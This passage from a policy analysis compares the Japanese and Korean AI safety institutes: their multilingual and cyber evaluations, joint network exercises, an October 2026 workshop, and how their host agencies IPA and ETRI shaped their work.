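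Kim also explains why Korea wants its own tests. The same model can behave safely in English and less safely in Korean, so a good result abroad is weak evidence of how safely it will behave with Korean users. Kim thinks evaluators in a cyber attack test should watch an agent look for a flaw, break into a simulated system and try to reach its target. This is closer to a real attack than J-AISI's test with known flaws in one piece of software, but it takes longer and costs more because evaluators have to repeat long runs many times.

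K-AISI is still planning its next two projects. One is an isolated test facility that would give Korean companies computers and evaluation tools, and where an agent that misbehaved during a test could not damage other systems. The other is a portal where the public could report harm. Kim wants the institute to find out what caused the reported harm and help prevent it from happening again.

### Joint tests and the Japan–Korea workshop

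A small institute can learn to test models by working with others. The international network of AI safety institutes has run several joint exercises in which members evaluate the same models and compare results. Japan and Korea took part in the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese and Korean. Participants translated thousands of prompts, used a language model to grade the answers, and had people check the grades. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, which supports Kim's argument for testing in Korean.

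The exercise suited new institutes because they contributed native speakers and knowledge of local law and culture, and did not need a developer's permission or a large computer. This explains how K-AISI could take part so soon after opening. The 76 days are not evidence that K-AISI could already have tested a frontier model by itself.

The network published full reports on the second and third exercises in July 2025. The third examined agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks. At the network's meeting in San Diego that December, J-AISI presented its free evaluation software to the other members. The members also agreed to give the network a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. In February 2026 they published a paper on where they agreed about AI evaluation and which questions remained open.

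Until October 2026, J-AISI's international work consisted mainly of network meetings, conferences and agreements with American companies. On 8 and 9 October, 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and Korean institutes met for the institutes' first joint technical workshop. On the first day, the Korean institute presented its policy research and its evaluations of models and systems. The Japanese institute presented its trials with companies in health care and robotics, and its work on data and on checking whether products meet standards.

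On the second day, J-AISI explained JAI-Trust, and the two sides discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures. K-AISI then presented its work on multimodal red teaming, in which evaluators attack a model through pictures or sound as well as text. J-AISI could learn from this, because the detailed example in its own red-teaming guide uses only text.

J-AISI described the workshop as a foundation for sharing information regularly. According to 春夏冬, its announcement mentioned no signed agreement or plan for joint work. The workshop's main result so far is that people doing similar jobs have met. A joint test would be a natural next step, since both institutes have to evaluate foreign models in languages that the developers know less well than English.

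### Did IPA and ETRI shape the work?

The workshop programme fits the theory that an institute's work resembles its host agency's. J-AISI's staff talked about standards and trials with companies, and its host, IPA, writes guidance and certifies products. K-AISI's staff, who work within a laboratory, ETRI, talked about testing and attacking models. J-AISI's publications before October 2026 also fit the theory, since nearly all were guides, surveys or tools to help companies follow the guides.

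But the Japanese government had asked for this kind of work from the start, and Hiramoto still said in December 2024 that J-AISI was not a research organisation. An institute given the same tasks would have written guides even inside RIKEN. The government chose IPA and the tasks at about the same time, so J-AISI's early output cannot show whether the host or the tasks mattered more.

The events of 2026 are more informative, because the government changed J-AISI's instructions and budget but kept it inside IPA. *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reports that the cabinet also revised its AI policy to call for much stronger capabilities at the institute. By October, J-AISI was testing models. Two tests with an existing benchmark are a modest start, but they show that IPA's habits were not what had kept J-AISI from testing.

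IPA's influence is easier to see in what J-AISI did with the results. Much of the GLM-5.3 report is about how a company's security staff should decide which software flaws to repair first. J-AISI proposes that they consider evidence about which flaws AI models can exploit, along with the usual information, such as how severe a flaw is and whether criminals already use it. They would check which flaw the model actually exploited, and whether their company runs the affected software and has installed the repair. J-AISI has not tested whether this leads to better decisions. IPA has given companies this kind of advice for years, and an institute in a university might never have thought of it.

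The choice of cyber attacks as the subject is weaker evidence of IPA's influence, because J-AISI would probably have started with the same subject at another agency. After Mythos, governments were worried about AI and hacking. UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 for its cyber abilities, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones.

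Much of Japan's laboratory research on testing AI takes place at J-AISI's partners. In October 2026 NICT announced a project with two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, to put into use a testing platform that NICT is developing. The platform automatically asks a generative AI awkward questions and keeps checking it over time, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026). J-AISI might have had colleagues with such a platform in its own organization if the government had put it in NICT, but in IPA it has to get the same help through a partnership agreement.

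Korea fits the theory less well than it first appears to, because ETRI also writes standards. Its researchers spent five years on a testing standard, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which came out in November 2025. ETRI says it covers tests of the training data and the finished model, including tests for bias, hostile inputs and declining performance over time. An ETRI researcher is also editing an international standard for AI red teaming, due in December 2027. K-AISI could therefore have specialised in standards, like J-AISI, and found plenty of expertise at ETRI.

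The Korean government gave K-AISI an evaluation division and a technology division instead. The institute's 80 volunteers, consulting service and planned public portal fit a government that wants people to trust AI and companies to sell it abroad, and ETRI's research culture does not explain them. ETRI may have influenced K-AISI's mandate, but the mandate explains most of what the institute went on to produce.
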